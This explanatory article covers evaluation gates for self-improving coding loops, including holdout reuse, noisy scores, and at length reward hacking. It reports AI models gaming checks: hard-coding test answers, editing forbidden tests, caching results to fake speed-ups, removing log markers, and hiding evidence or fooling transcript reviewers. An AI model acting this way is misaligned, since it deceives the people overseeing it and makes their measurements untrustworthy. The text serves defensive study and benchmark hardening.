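Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how much participants in machine-learning competitions can learn about a test's answers from their scores on a public leaderboard. If a test has 4,000 yes/no questions, a participant could submit 400 sets of random answers, keep the sets that score above 50%, and combine them by majority vote. The vote adds up each set's small advantage over chance on these particular questions, so the combined answers would score about 57%. The participant would still score about 50% on any other questions, because they have learned nothing about the subject.

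A promotion loop can do much the same thing without anyone intending it. It keeps programs whose quirks happen to suit the tests, and the generator combines those programs in later rounds.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) give a second demonstration in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated data with 10,000 random attributes and random labels, so no classifier could be expected to be right more than half the time on new data. An analyst selected the 500 attributes that seemed most useful, considering only those that also correlated with the labels in a separate set of 10,000 examples. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on that separate set because the analyst had already used it to choose the attributes.

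### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which controls the loop's access to a second set of tests. They call this set a holdout, but its results would influence selection in a promotion loop, so it is a protected part of the steering set. The final measurement still needs separate tests.

```
limit = T + noise(2σ)
for each candidate:
    if budget < 1: stop answering
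    s = score on the open steering set
    h = score on the protected set
    if |h − s| > limit + noise(4σ):
        budget = budget − 1
        limit  = T + noise(2σ)
        return h + noise(σ)
    else:
        return s
```

If the two scores roughly agree, the loop gets back the open-test score it already has, which reveals almost nothing about the protected tests. If they disagree, the candidate has probably overfitted to the open tests, so the loop gets the protected score with random noise added, and the budget drops by one. `T` is the permitted gap, for example 0.04, and `noise(x)` is a random number from a Laplace distribution with scale x.

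Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer stays within a chosen tolerance of the candidate's true score until the budget runs out, even if each new candidate depends on all the earlier answers. The number of candidates can grow exponentially with the size of the protected set, as long as few of them overfit. The proof assumes that the protected tests are drawn independently from the kind of task that matters, and that the loop has no other access to them. Detailed error messages would violate the second assumption. Coding benchmarks may not fully meet the first, because tasks from the same software project tend to resemble each other.

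The proof by Dwork and colleagues also requires about 70 million tests for 1,000 candidates, ten cases of overfitting, a tolerance of five points and 95% confidence. They state that the parameter values in the proof are not meant for direct use. They repeated the experiment on random data with looser settings and 10,000 protected examples, and Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result. A 2019 paper, *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, gives a different error bound, but it still can't rule out errors of 18 points at 95% confidence when the permitted gap is four points. With a few hundred coding tasks, then, Thresholdout is a sensible precaution, but it provides no useful guarantee.

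### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed a simpler algorithm for a narrower purpose. It keeps track only of the best score so far:

```
best = −infinity
for each candidate:
    score = score on the test set
    if score > best + step:
        best = score, rounded to a multiple of step
    return best
```

A candidate that doesn't beat the record by at least `step` gets the old record back instead of its own score. Most submissions in the attack with random answers would therefore reveal almost nothing. Blum and Hardt also give a version that automatically sets the step to one standard error of the paired difference between the candidate and the current best. This threshold is low, since a candidate no better than the record would pass it by luck about 15% of the time.

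The guarantee limits the gap between the reported record and the true quality of the best candidate so far. After *k* candidates on *n* tests, this gap is at most on the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3). If the loop sees every score, the gap can grow in proportion to √(*k*/*n*). On 4,000 tests, going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises the first expression by only about 11% but multiplies the second by ten.

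The Ladder also assumes that the tests are independent, and the loop must again see only the algorithm's answers. It further assumes one record per participant. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of tests it needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Parallel searches that share code but keep separate records would count as several accounts.

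Blum and Hardt tried the Ladder on 1,785 real submissions to a competition on photo quality, and the rankings hardly changed. This suggests that the Ladder does little harm to honest participants, but the competition had seen little overfitting, so it was a weak test of whether the Ladder prevents it. The Ladder's formal guarantee requires more tests than most coding benchmarks have. Keeping the error below ten points over 1,000 candidates, with a step of five points, takes at least 50,000 tests.

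The safest approach with a small benchmark is to use the held-out tests very rarely. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) describes a loop that optimises programs for graphics processors. The loop keeps one hardware workload hidden throughout the search and scores the winning program on it once, at the end.

### An experiment with three separate sets

Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, separate the different uses of a benchmark. They study coding agents that rewrite their own small scaffold, which consists of a system prompt and control code. The control code has the model write a solution, tests it and allows one more attempt. Because testing every proposed edit would take a lot of compute, they use a formula to predict which edits are worth testing. The formula combines the parent agent's score with eight numbers computed from the text of the edit.

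HumanEval+, a benchmark of short Python problems, supplies the tasks, in three sets:

| Set | Tasks | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting | 16 | Score 96 trial edits, from which each run calculates its formula |
| Steering | 48 | Score the tested edits, and so choose the parents and the final version |
| Held-out | 100 | Measure the final version |

In each of 24 rounds, the agent proposes eight edits, and the loop tests the one with the highest predicted value. After the last round, the loop returns the version that solved the most steering tasks. One comparison method predicts an edit's value from the parent's score alone, and another uses the parent-selection rule of the Huxley-Gödel Machine. Every method used the same number of evaluations, and Darzi and colleagues ran each method 12 times.

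The separate held-out set matters for a fair comparison. A score of about 85% on 48 tasks has a standard error of five points, so luck probably accounts for part of the final version's steering score. The prediction methods choose the final version from 25 tested versions, while the Huxley-Gödel rule chooses it from 177, so the winner's curse may inflate their steering scores by different amounts, but it doesn't affect the held-out scores.

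With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, the full formula averaged 87.0% on the held-out tasks, compared with 85.1% for the Huxley-Gödel rule, 84.2% for the parent's score alone and 81.2% for the original scaffold. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the full formula averaged 86.6% and the Huxley-Gödel rule 86.5%. For four comparisons, Darzi and colleagues report intervals and a probability from a permutation test:

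| Model | Full formula compared with | Gain in points | 95% interval | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Parent's score alone | 2.83 | 0.65 to 5.01 | 1% |
| GPT-4o | Huxley-Gödel rule | 1.92 | −0.87 to 4.70 | 9% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Parent's score alone | 1.25 | −0.83 to 3.33 | 12% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Best of the 96 trial edits | 1.50 | −1.68 to 4.68 | 17% |

The last column is based on the idea that if two methods were equally good, the difference in each of the 12 runs would be as likely to favour one as the other. There are 4,096 ways to assign plus and minus signs to 12 differences, and for the first comparison only 42 of them give a total at least as large as the observed one.

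For GPT-4o and problems like these, the gain of 2.83 points would justify replacing the simpler formula with the full one. Its p-value is still about 4% after we multiply it by four to allow for the four comparisons. But a team that needs a gain of at least one point to make switching worthwhile couldn't yet be confident of getting it, because the interval for the gain starts at 0.65.

The gain of 1.92 points would not justify replacing the Huxley-Gödel rule, because the interval includes a loss of almost a point. A team that already uses the rule should keep it or collect more evidence. If the average gain and the variation stayed the same, about 23 runs instead of 12 would be enough to put the whole interval above zero. A team that used neither method could reasonably start with the full formula, because its average is higher and the team has no existing method to replace.

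These intervals describe how results vary between runs on the same 100 problems, and the results might differ on other problems. The intervals also compare methods, not individual scaffolds. The held-out scores of the full formula's 12 final versions had a standard deviation of 2.7 points, so any one version would need its own comparison with the incumbent before promotion.

### Noisy scores in a search at Google DeepMind

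A team at Google DeepMind ran into these problems while using AlphaEvolve to improve *probes*, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. The team's probes were meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a search through about 2,500 designs. The harness trained a probe for each design and measured its errors. Because training starts from random values, the same design can score well on one attempt and badly on the next.

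The error score dropped sharply early in the run. The team believes much of this drop came from "climbing randomness", meaning that the search kept designs that had been lucky in training. Those designs' errors on separate test data fell by less than their search scores did.

In response, the team changed the harness to train each design several times from different starting values. Averaging four runs halves this kind of noise but quadruples the cost. To judge whether more repeats were worth the money, the team simulated a simplified search in which every program had a random true improvement and a random measurement error. Such a simulation shows how much apparent progress luck alone can produce, and it costs almost nothing because it doesn't require training any probes.

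The team also recommends starting with a small search and keeping track of measures that the loop does not optimise. If these lag behind the search score, developers should find out why before they pay for a larger run.

For the final comparison, the team trained each design 100 times, chose the attempt that did best on validation data and measured it on test data. They then resampled the attempts to see how often one design would beat another. AlphaEvolve's final design beat its starting design in more than 96% of the resamples. It beat the team's best hand-made design about half the time, so the search had matched the human designers but not clearly beaten them.

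The search score included some long prompts of a kind that the main experiments reserved for testing, so the search and test data were not fully separate. Kramár and colleagues doubt that this distorted the results much, because the same design also did well with a different model and different data. Testing the design on new long prompts would have checked this more directly.

Late in the run, the best programs began to contain strange comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention" and "frequency modulators". The team suspects the cause was one of its prompts, which told the model to propose a crazy idea that nobody else would think of. The harness scored only the probe's errors, so nothing in the gate discouraged such comments. AlphaEvolve also shows successful programs to the model as examples, which may have helped the comments spread. The design from the end of the run still had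 a lower test error than an early one (2.53% vs. 2.87%). Odd comments therefore don't prove that code is bad, but they make it harder for a person to check what the code does before using it.

### A usable acceptance rule

A gate for a coding agent's scaffold could combine these lessons in four steps. The numbers are suggestions and depend on how serious a mistake would be.

1. Before the search, decide on the smallest gain worth having, such as 4 points on the benchmark. A change that adds 200 lines for a gain of 0.3 points isn't worth promoting, even if the gain is real.
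2. Run the candidate and the incumbent at least three times each on the same steering tasks. Continue only if the average gain reaches the minimum.
3. Check for regressions on tasks that the incumbent solves reliably, and repeat any that the candidate fails. Reject the candidate if it fails one of them consistently.
4. Run both versions on fresh tasks. Promote the candidate if its gain is more than two standard errors above zero.

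The repeats in step 3 prevent many false rejections. Suppose an agent solves each of 40 easy tasks 99% of the time. It will fail at least one in a third of runs, so a gate that allowed no failures would often reject a candidate just as reliable as the incumbent. A single failed test is enough to reject a deterministic program such as the parser.

Step 4 requires the most tasks. If the two versions differ on a tenth of the tasks and the true gain is 4 points, about 500 fresh tasks give an 80% chance of confirming it. With only 100, the measured gain would have to exceed 6 points, so a team could confidently promote only large improvements and would miss most true gains of 4 points.

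Each confirmation also makes the fresh tasks less useful. A candidate with no real gain passes step 4 about 2% of the time, but if the team tests ten such candidates, the chance that at least one passes is about 20%. The team should therefore run this step only on the winner of a whole search, and report to the generator only whether that candidate passed. After a few confirmations, the team can move the tasks to the steering set and needs new ones for step 4.

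Where the new tasks come from matters as much as how many there are. If the script that produced the parser's original test files never puts a line break inside quotation marks, the faulty parser will pass all 500 of the next 500 files from that script. Files from real customers are much more likely to contain such a line break, for example in a postal address.

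## When candidates exploit the evaluator

Files from real customers would expose the faulty parser, but not one that had tampered with the harness's clock, because that parser would look fast on any file. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a candidate scores well by exploiting the evaluator instead of doing the intended task.

### Why search finds the weak points

A loop tries many candidates and keeps whatever scores well, so it can keep code that exploits a weakness in the harness even if the generator didn't intend to cheat. Suppose the parser's harness checks a candidate's output on the sample files and then times it on the same files. The model might add a cache, a common and respectable technique in which a program stores results for reuse. During the timing run, every table is already stored from the output check, so the new parser finishes in 2 milliseconds. The gate accepts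 it, and later candidates descend from it because it has the fastest time.

A longer search is more likely to find an exploit. If one candidate in 5,000 contains one, a run of 100 candidates has a 2% chance of finding it, while a run of 10,000 has an 86% chance. Once a candidate has the exploit, its descendants inherit it, so a growing share of bad candidates passes. Random mistakes don't grow this way, because a gate that accepts 2% of bad candidates by chance accepts the same share of 10,000 as of 100. Repeating the test can reveal a lucky score, which usually drops the second time, but it doesn't reveal the exploit because the cached parser is just as fast on every repeat.

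*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, each with visible tests that check features one at a time and held-out tests that combine the same features. When asked for a C compiler, OpenAI's Codex agent produced a program that recognised the visible test programs and printed stored answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search over candidate programs ranked them by their visible test scores, so it returned the program with stored answers instead of the compiler.

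*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) treats this pattern as a working sign of over-optimisation. If Ĵ is the score the loop sees and J is an independent measure of quality, the sign is a step from version *t* to version *t* + 1 in which

Ĵ(*t* + 1) > Ĵ(*t*) and J(*t* + 1) < J(*t*).

Between the two compilers, Ĵ rose from 53% to 97% while J fell from 43% to zero, so the gap Ĵ − J grew from 10 percentage points to 97. Checking for a rise in Ĵ and a fall in J misses some exploits, because an exploit may be present from the first version or may raise Ĵ without changing J. The cache raises Ĵ without changing J, since the parser still takes as long as before on any file it hasn't seen.

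### Common forms and their traces

Four forms of exploit come up repeatedly in coding loops:

| Form | What the candidate does | Traces in scores or logs |
|---|---|---|
| Special-casing visible tests | Recognises particular test inputs and returns the expected answers | High visible scores with low held-out scores; values from the tests appear in the code |
| Interfering with measurement | Alters the tests, the clock or the comparison of answers | Impossible speeds; changes to files outside the task; an outside clock gives a different time |
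| Reusing stored answers | Returns a result from an earlier run or from a file it found | The first call is slow and the rest take almost no time; the gain vanishes on new inputs |
| Putting task-specific hints in the scaffold | Adds advice that fits only certain benchmark tasks | Gains on a few tasks and none on new ones; task names or file paths appear in the prompt |

None of these traces proves an exploit. A cache may be useful in real software, and a parser may need a special case for an odd file format. An agent can also remove traces, as one in the Darwin Gödel Machine did when it removed the log markers that one check relied on. The logs therefore need the same write protection as the tests and scores.

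Hints in the scaffold are easy to overlook because they look like ordinary advice. A line in the system prompt might name the file to edit in one benchmark task, which raises the score without making the agent better at programming. Hard-coded task hints of this kind appeared in Henry Pan's scaffold experiments despite instructions against them. Searching each new scaffold for names and phrases from the steering tasks, and measuring its gain on tasks from other projects, is more dependable than instructions alone.

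The first section described a system that rewrites its scaffold and trains its model in one loop. The Darwin Agent Team's *HarnessX* (2026), the paper on that system, treats reward hacking as a predictable risk of rewriting the scaffold. A critic assesses each proposed edit, and a fixed rule then accepts or rejects it. The same model writes the edits and acts as the critic, so the fixed rule is the more independent safeguard.

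### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a system for writing *kernels*, the small programs that run calculations on a graphics processor (GPU). It used language models to translate operations from PyTorch, a machine-learning library, into kernels for Nvidia's CUDA platform, then used evolutionary search to look for faster versions. The company claimed speeds 10 to 100 times those of plain PyTorch, according to Hackster's *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

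Outsiders who ran the kernels could not reproduce the speed-ups. One of them, Twitter user @main_horse, found that the system could cheat. A flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory let kernels avoid the correctness check in a number of cases, so a kernel could get a record time for a wrong answer. Import AI (2025), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, compares this to the system marking its own homework.

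The company published a correction within days. In the text, preserved on the Scrapbox wiki page *AI CUDA Engineer*, it confirms the memory exploit and says the system could also find others in the benchmark's tasks. By then it had strengthened the harness against many of these loopholes. It apologised to readers and promised to revise the paper and its results.

Sakana AI's later paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), measured how much such loopholes can add to a result. The researchers ran their improved system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a public benchmark for kernel writing. Its kernels averaged 3.13 times PyTorch's speed on all the tasks and 1.49 times after the researchers excluded the contaminated ones. Some cheating kernels had shown false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

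Many of the loopholes were in the tasks themselves. In some, the correct output hardly varied with the input, and in others the numbers were so small that rounding errors could exceed them. A kernel could skip part of the calculation in these tasks and still pass.

The improved system shows the model up to five earlier kernels that passed the correctness check, ordered from slowest to fastest. A kernel that got the fastest time by exploiting the evaluator would therefore appear last, as the example to beat.

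### More evidence from GPU kernels

Other teams have met the same problem. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a later kernel benchmark, sorts its agents' exploits into three families. Some kernels moved work to parallel processes that the timer didn't cover. Others stored results during the correctness check and returned them during the timing run, as the cached parser does. A third group manipulated the environment the harness ran in. Some kernels delayed the calculation until the harness compared the answers, after timing had ended.

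Exploits are especially likely to be promoted when legitimate candidates fail. In *Kevin* (2025), a project that trained models to write kernels, an early, smaller model often copied the PyTorch reference instead of writing a kernel. When the model could not produce a correct kernel, the copies were probably the only attempts to earn a positive reward, so training reinforced them strongly. The team switched to a more capable model, but it sometimes rewrote only the simple parts of a task and used PyTorch for the computationally heavy part. The team then gave zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's functional operators.

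*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an earlier paper by the SpecBench team, followed such loops over 100 steps. The agents saw only how fast a kernel ran on its own. The researchers then put the kernel into a complete model and checked whether training sped up. In 73.8% of the runs on KernelBench, the visible score improved but training speed did not. The gap between the two success rates widened from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

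The paper counts every such run as reward hacking, which is broader than the definition used here. A kernel can be faster on its own without speeding up a large model, because moving data to and from the kernel takes most of the time. The 73.8% is therefore an upper limit on exploits, deliberate or accidental. The widening gap is still a problem for a promotion gate, because promoting code based on the visible score would have been wrong whether or not the run exploited the evaluator.

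By contrast, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports that reward hacking became less common over successive accepted agents, which improve by rewriting their own scaffolds. The decline appeared on KernelBench tasks, which played no part in choosing the agents. The researchers had deliberately separated the score that an agent optimises while working on a task from the score that decides which agents survive. They can't say which rewrites caused the decline, but the result suggests that more rounds need not mean more hacking if the loop selects on a different score from the one its candidates are trying to raise.

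### When honest work cannot pass

Measuring how often models cheat is hard because a reviewer has to decide whether each success was honest. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoided this by making honest success impossible. It altered the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the task description and told models to follow the description, so a model could pass only by violating it.

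The researchers altered the tests either by changing the expected answer of a single test or by adding a test that required a different answer to the same call. The models were able to edit the test files, though the instructions forbade it, and could submit up to ten times with feedback on failures. The researchers used 349 tasks from SWE-bench and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of smaller programming problems.

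OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of the smaller problems with one changed answer. OpenAI's o3 passed 49% of the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%. The Claude models mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, such as returning different results on successive calls or creating values that counted as equal to anything.

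The contradictory tests give clearer evidence. If a single test differs from the description, a model might sincerely believe the test reflects what the user now wants. But no ordinary program can pass two tests that require different answers to the same question, so a model that passes both must have used a trick.

These rates don't measure how often the models cheat on tasks they can solve, and the models date from 2025. But candidates sometimes face the same situation in real harnesses. Some SWE-bench tests, for example, required names that weren't in the task description.

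Small changes to the instructions had a large effect on how often models cheated. On the smaller problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated up to 92% of the time under loose instructions. When it was instructed to stop and explain any flaw in the tests, it cheated 1% of the time, though o3 still cheated 33% of the time with the same instruction.

The researchers also gave models a formal way to give up and ask for a human. On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, this reduced cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. A promotion loop could offer the same option and send the tests that models flag to a person for repair.

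### One model with three scores

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, could not reliably estimate the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one case it hid an exploit in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

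METR calculated the time horizon in three ways. If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, the estimate is 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. If cheating counts as success, the estimate exceeds 270 hours. Excluding attempts with cheating gives 71 hours, but the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the long tasks then have no data.

METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, the test suite already had few long tasks, with only five of 228 taking 16 hours or more. METR relied on other benchmark results and the general trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

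How to count an attempt that exploits the evaluator depends on the purpose of the evaluation. If the purpose is to measure what a model can do, the attempt may reveal little, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. The decision at a promotion gate is easier because it concerns only the submitted code, and code that works only by cheating should fail. Even then, every exploit that reviewers miss is scored as a success.

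### Hidden checks and varied inputs

Hiding the tests is the most direct defence against special-casing. In *ImpossibleBench*, it reduced the cheating rate on SWE-bench tasks to almost zero, but the models also solved fewer of the normal tasks. Making the tests read-only maintained performance on the normal tasks and stopped models from editing the tests, though models could still special-case the tests they read. A loop can combine the two by giving the generator read-only access to some of the tests and hiding the rest.

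The evidence on how much hidden tests add is mixed. *EvilGenie* (Gabor and Lynch, 2025) compared hidden tests with a language model that judged the code. It found that the judge was highly effective in clear cases and that the hidden tests improved detection very little. In SpecBench, by contrast, hidden tests revealed large differences between programs with almost identical scores on the visible tests.

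The two benchmarks mostly expose different faults. In EvilGenie, agents can tamper with the tests of short programming problems, and a reader can usually see this in the code. In SpecBench, the usual failure was a large program whose parts worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. This kind of failure is more an ordinary false acceptance than an exploit, and only running the code is likely to reveal it.

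Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. The compiler had passed a standard suite of more than 900 programs, but it passed only 83.3% of their held-out tests. In most of the failures, it accepted an invalid program, an error the standard suite did not test for.

Varying the inputs works against candidates that store answers. After the AI CUDA Engineer affair, Sakana AI built a harness that tests each kernel with several starting states and input configurations and times it with more than one method. For the parser, it would be enough to time each candidate on files it didn't see during the correctness check. New files don't stop a candidate from tampering with the clock, so the timing, like the comparison of answers, should run in a process that the candidate can't reach.

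### Alarms for implausible gains

An unusually high score is often a sign of an exploit. *CUDA-L1* (2025), another project that trained a model to write kernels, used a second model to examine the code whenever the reward jumped. This checker was given the three most similar cases from a growing database of known hacks. The project also reduced the reward for extreme scores, legitimate or not, so that a single kernel couldn't dominate the training.

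The limits of the hardware provide a firmer threshold. SOL-ExecBench compares each kernel with the fastest time theoretically possible on the processor, so anything faster must be an error or an exploit. Similarly, a parser can't finish before the computer has read the file. But this check misses modest false gains. A candidate that falsely appears 15% faster would pass, and in a mature loop 15% may be a very attractive improvement.

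Asking the generator to check itself has given poor results. In an earlier study by the SpecBench team, the model reviewed its search for signs of hacking after every improvement in the visible score. The hacking rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on kernel tasks but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on a benchmark of scheduling and packing problems. Reviews at random steps helped on kernel tasks at a rate of 15%, but not at 10% or 20%, so the benefit may depend on settings that a team can't know in advance.

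### Reviewing transcripts

A *transcript* records an agent's messages, commands and edits, and can reveal an exploit that the scores don't show. ImpossibleBench tested two Claude models as reviewers of transcripts known to contain cheating. They caught 86% to 89% of the cases on small problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks. Some of the missed cases included a plausible excuse. In one, Claude Opus 4.1 justified the wrong behaviour as "backward compatibility", and the reviewer accepted that.

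These detection rates would be useful for auditing a benchmark, but a search gets many attempts. If a reviewer catches 60% of exploits and the search proposes ten, the chance that at least one gets through is over 99%. Even with 89% detection, it is about 69%. This calculation assumes the reviewer's misses are independent. If the reviewer consistently misses one type of exploit, the search only has to find that type.

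Rejecting candidates whose transcripts are flagged also selects for exploits and explanations that fool the reviewer. METR sees a similar danger in training, and credits OpenAI for not training its models against their written reasoning, because such training would put pressure on them to conceal their intentions. OpenAI's reported incidents with GPT-5.6 Sol already included attempts to have another copy of the model hide evidence. A team can reduce the pressure to fool the reviewer by withholding the reviewer's explanation from the generator and having people read a random sample of the transcripts that passed.

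### Attacking the harness before the loop does

In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) look for exploits in a harness in advance, whereas teams usually repair one after someone has found an exploit. They first had three leading models attack 1,968 command-line tasks without seeing the tests. The models passed 323 of the tasks (16%) without doing the work. Because the prompt asked for shortcuts, this figure measures how many tasks can be exploited, not how often agents exploit them unprompted.

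Some tasks had several independent weaknesses. One asked for a virtual display with three screen resolutions. One agent replaced the program that reports the resolutions with a fake that printed the expected lines, another installed empty packages with the right names, and a third started a dummy process. Repairing any one of these would have left the others open, so the method works in rounds:

1. A *hacker* agent gets up to three attempts to pass the tests without doing the task. If all of them fail, the loop stops.
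2. A *fixer* agent changes the tests to block the successful exploit.
3. A *solver* agent attempts the task honestly. The loop keeps the repair only if the solver passes.

The hacker can read the tests, which gives it an advantage over the agents that the harness will later face. On a kernel task, where speed-up is the original's running time divided by the candidate's, it reached a false speed-up of more than 93,000 times by slowing down the original. None of 49 attempts by a stronger model that couldn't see the tests used this method. Tasks with the same underlying harness also share their repairs, and in one KernelBench task every line of the final checks came from work on other tasks.

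The hacker and fixer used Gemini 3 Flash, a relatively small Google model. On KernelBench, their repairs reduced the attack success rate of the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro from 76% to zero, and that of Claude Opus 4.7 from 61% to zero. The success rate of attacks based on publicly known exploits fell from 62% to zero. The repairs were less effective on 77 tasks from Terminal-Bench, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 39% to 17% without hints and from 50% to 39% with descriptions of known exploits.

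The zeros on KernelBench don't rule out smaller false gains, because an attack counted as successful only if it produced a false speed-up of at least 12 times. The attackers also wrote their kernels only once, and Zhong and colleagues scored the same kernels against each version of the harness. A promotion loop gets new scores every round and can adapt. In Zhong and colleagues' own loop, the hacker was still finding new exploits when they stopped after 14 rounds.

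### What hardening costs

Stricter checks also reject honest work. On Terminal-Bench, where a solver agent tested every repair, the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76.1% to 65.2%. In one task, the fixer added a test that compared part of the calculation with a reference. The test blocked a fake solution but also rejected solvers that had legitimately changed the formula.

On KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues saved computing time by running a fixed reference solution in place of the solver agent. The reference never used the standard PyTorch function for loading a custom kernel, so nobody noticed when the fixer blocked that function. The final harness stopped every attack in the trial but also rejected every honest kernel. After the fixer saw the failed honest attempts and relaxed two checks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest pass rate returned to 98%, and the attacks still failed. But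 the same relaxation let 61% of unhinted attacks succeed on the earlier, round-five harness.

The odds formula from the previous section helps judge whether such a trade is worthwhile. On Terminal-Bench, an honest attempt was 1.9 times as likely to pass as an unhinted attack before hardening, and 3.9 times as likely afterwards. If half of all attempts were attacks, hardening would cut the attacks' share of passes from 34% to 20%, but the gate would lose about one in seven of the honest solutions it used to accept.

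That tradeoff is worthwhile for most loops, even when deciding which candidates enter the archive. An exploit does more harm there than a weak candidate because it outranks legitimate ones, so a team can admit candidates with small gains and still be strict about tampering.

Hardening the harness doesn't help if it can't distinguish real work from fake. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to delete a file securely by overwriting it several times. From inside the task's isolated environment, the result looks exactly like an ordinary deletion, so verifying the overwrites would require access to the underlying disk.

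## Feeding accepted code back into the search and into the agent itself

After a candidate passes automated evaluation, the loop needs a rule for what to keep. The rule determines which code the generator starts from in the next round, and therefore how far wrongly accepted code can spread. Some loops apply such rules to the agent's own scaffold.

### One incumbent or many

The simplest rule is *keep-or-revert*. The agent changes the current program, the harness scores the result, and the loop keeps the change if the score improved. Otherwise, the loop restores the previous version and the agent tries something else. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch (2026) uses this rule with an agent that experiments with the code that trains a small language model.

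This rule cannot undo a false acceptance. Once the parser that splits files at every line break becomes the incumbent, all later candidates derive from it, and reverting a failed change only restores the faulty version. If someone later adds a test with a quoted line break, the team has to restore the original parser from the version history and discard every change made since.

With an archive, each round goes like this:

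1. The loop chooses a parent from the stored programs, usually with a preference for high scorers.
2. The generator writes a modified version.
3. The harness scores it.
4. If the new version meets a minimum standard, the loop stores it next to its parent, even if it scored lower.

The original parser then stays available, as does a correct but slower one that takes 200 milliseconds. When the missing test is added, the loop already has a correct program to continue from. But until then, the faulty parsers get most of the attempts because they have the best times.

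Searches of this kind waste effort by re-adding code they have already deleted. In the median run that Pelleriti and colleagues recorded, about 30% of the lines added to a program were identical to lines that the same lineage had deleted, typically five iterations before. Some of these lines may be trivial, such as a closing bracket, but the pattern suggests that deleting faulty code from a lineage won't keep it out for long. Adding a test that the faulty code fails is safer.

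In a replay experiment, they took 36 record-setting programs and ran the prompt behind each one ten more times. The replays almost never reproduced the original program, but they typically reached 76% of its score with a different one. A team that distrusts an accepted program can therefore delete it and often recover much of its gain by running the prompt again.

Some late rounds may not be worth running. Pelleriti and colleagues also took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and used a conventional optimiser to adjust only their numerical constants, with 24 evaluations per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the adjusted program matched or beat the best score of the entire run.

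### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the archive rule to coding agents. The model's weights stay fixed, and the agent edits the Python code around the model, including its prompts, tools and workflow. The first agent has only two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. Each round produces one new agent in five steps.

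**Choosing a parent.** Zhang and colleagues give each agent in the archive a weight, and its chance of selection is its share of the total:

weight = 1/(1 + *e*^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

Here *α* is the agent's benchmark score and *n* is the number of its children that can still edit code. The first factor favours high scorers, and the second favours agents that the search has tried less often. Every agent with less than a perfect score keeps some chance of selection.

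**Diagnosis.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log and attempted patch from a task the parent failed. It then proposes one general improvement, written as a GitHub issue. The prompt also includes the benchmark's private tests, so information about them could reach the scaffold. Zhang and colleagues inspected the changes by hand and found no sign of memorised tests.

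**Self-edit.** The parent implements the proposal in a copy of its own code.

The new agent first attempts ten SWE-bench tasks to test whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. Agents that solve over 40% of these 60 tasks and rank among the best two in the archive attempt another 140. The first 60 tasks all come from two projects, Django and the documentation tool Sphinx, so an agent that is good at other kinds of software may never reach the last stage.

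**Archiving.** The loop keeps the agent if its code runs and it can still edit a codebase. It doesn't have to beat its parent.

After 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench subset, up from 20.0% for the first agent. Much of the progress came from practical changes, such as viewing selected lines of a file and replacing a single passage instead of overwriting the whole file. The agent also began to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best.

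Two ancestors of the best agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored below their parents. A keep-or-revert rule would have discarded both, along with the line that led to the final result.

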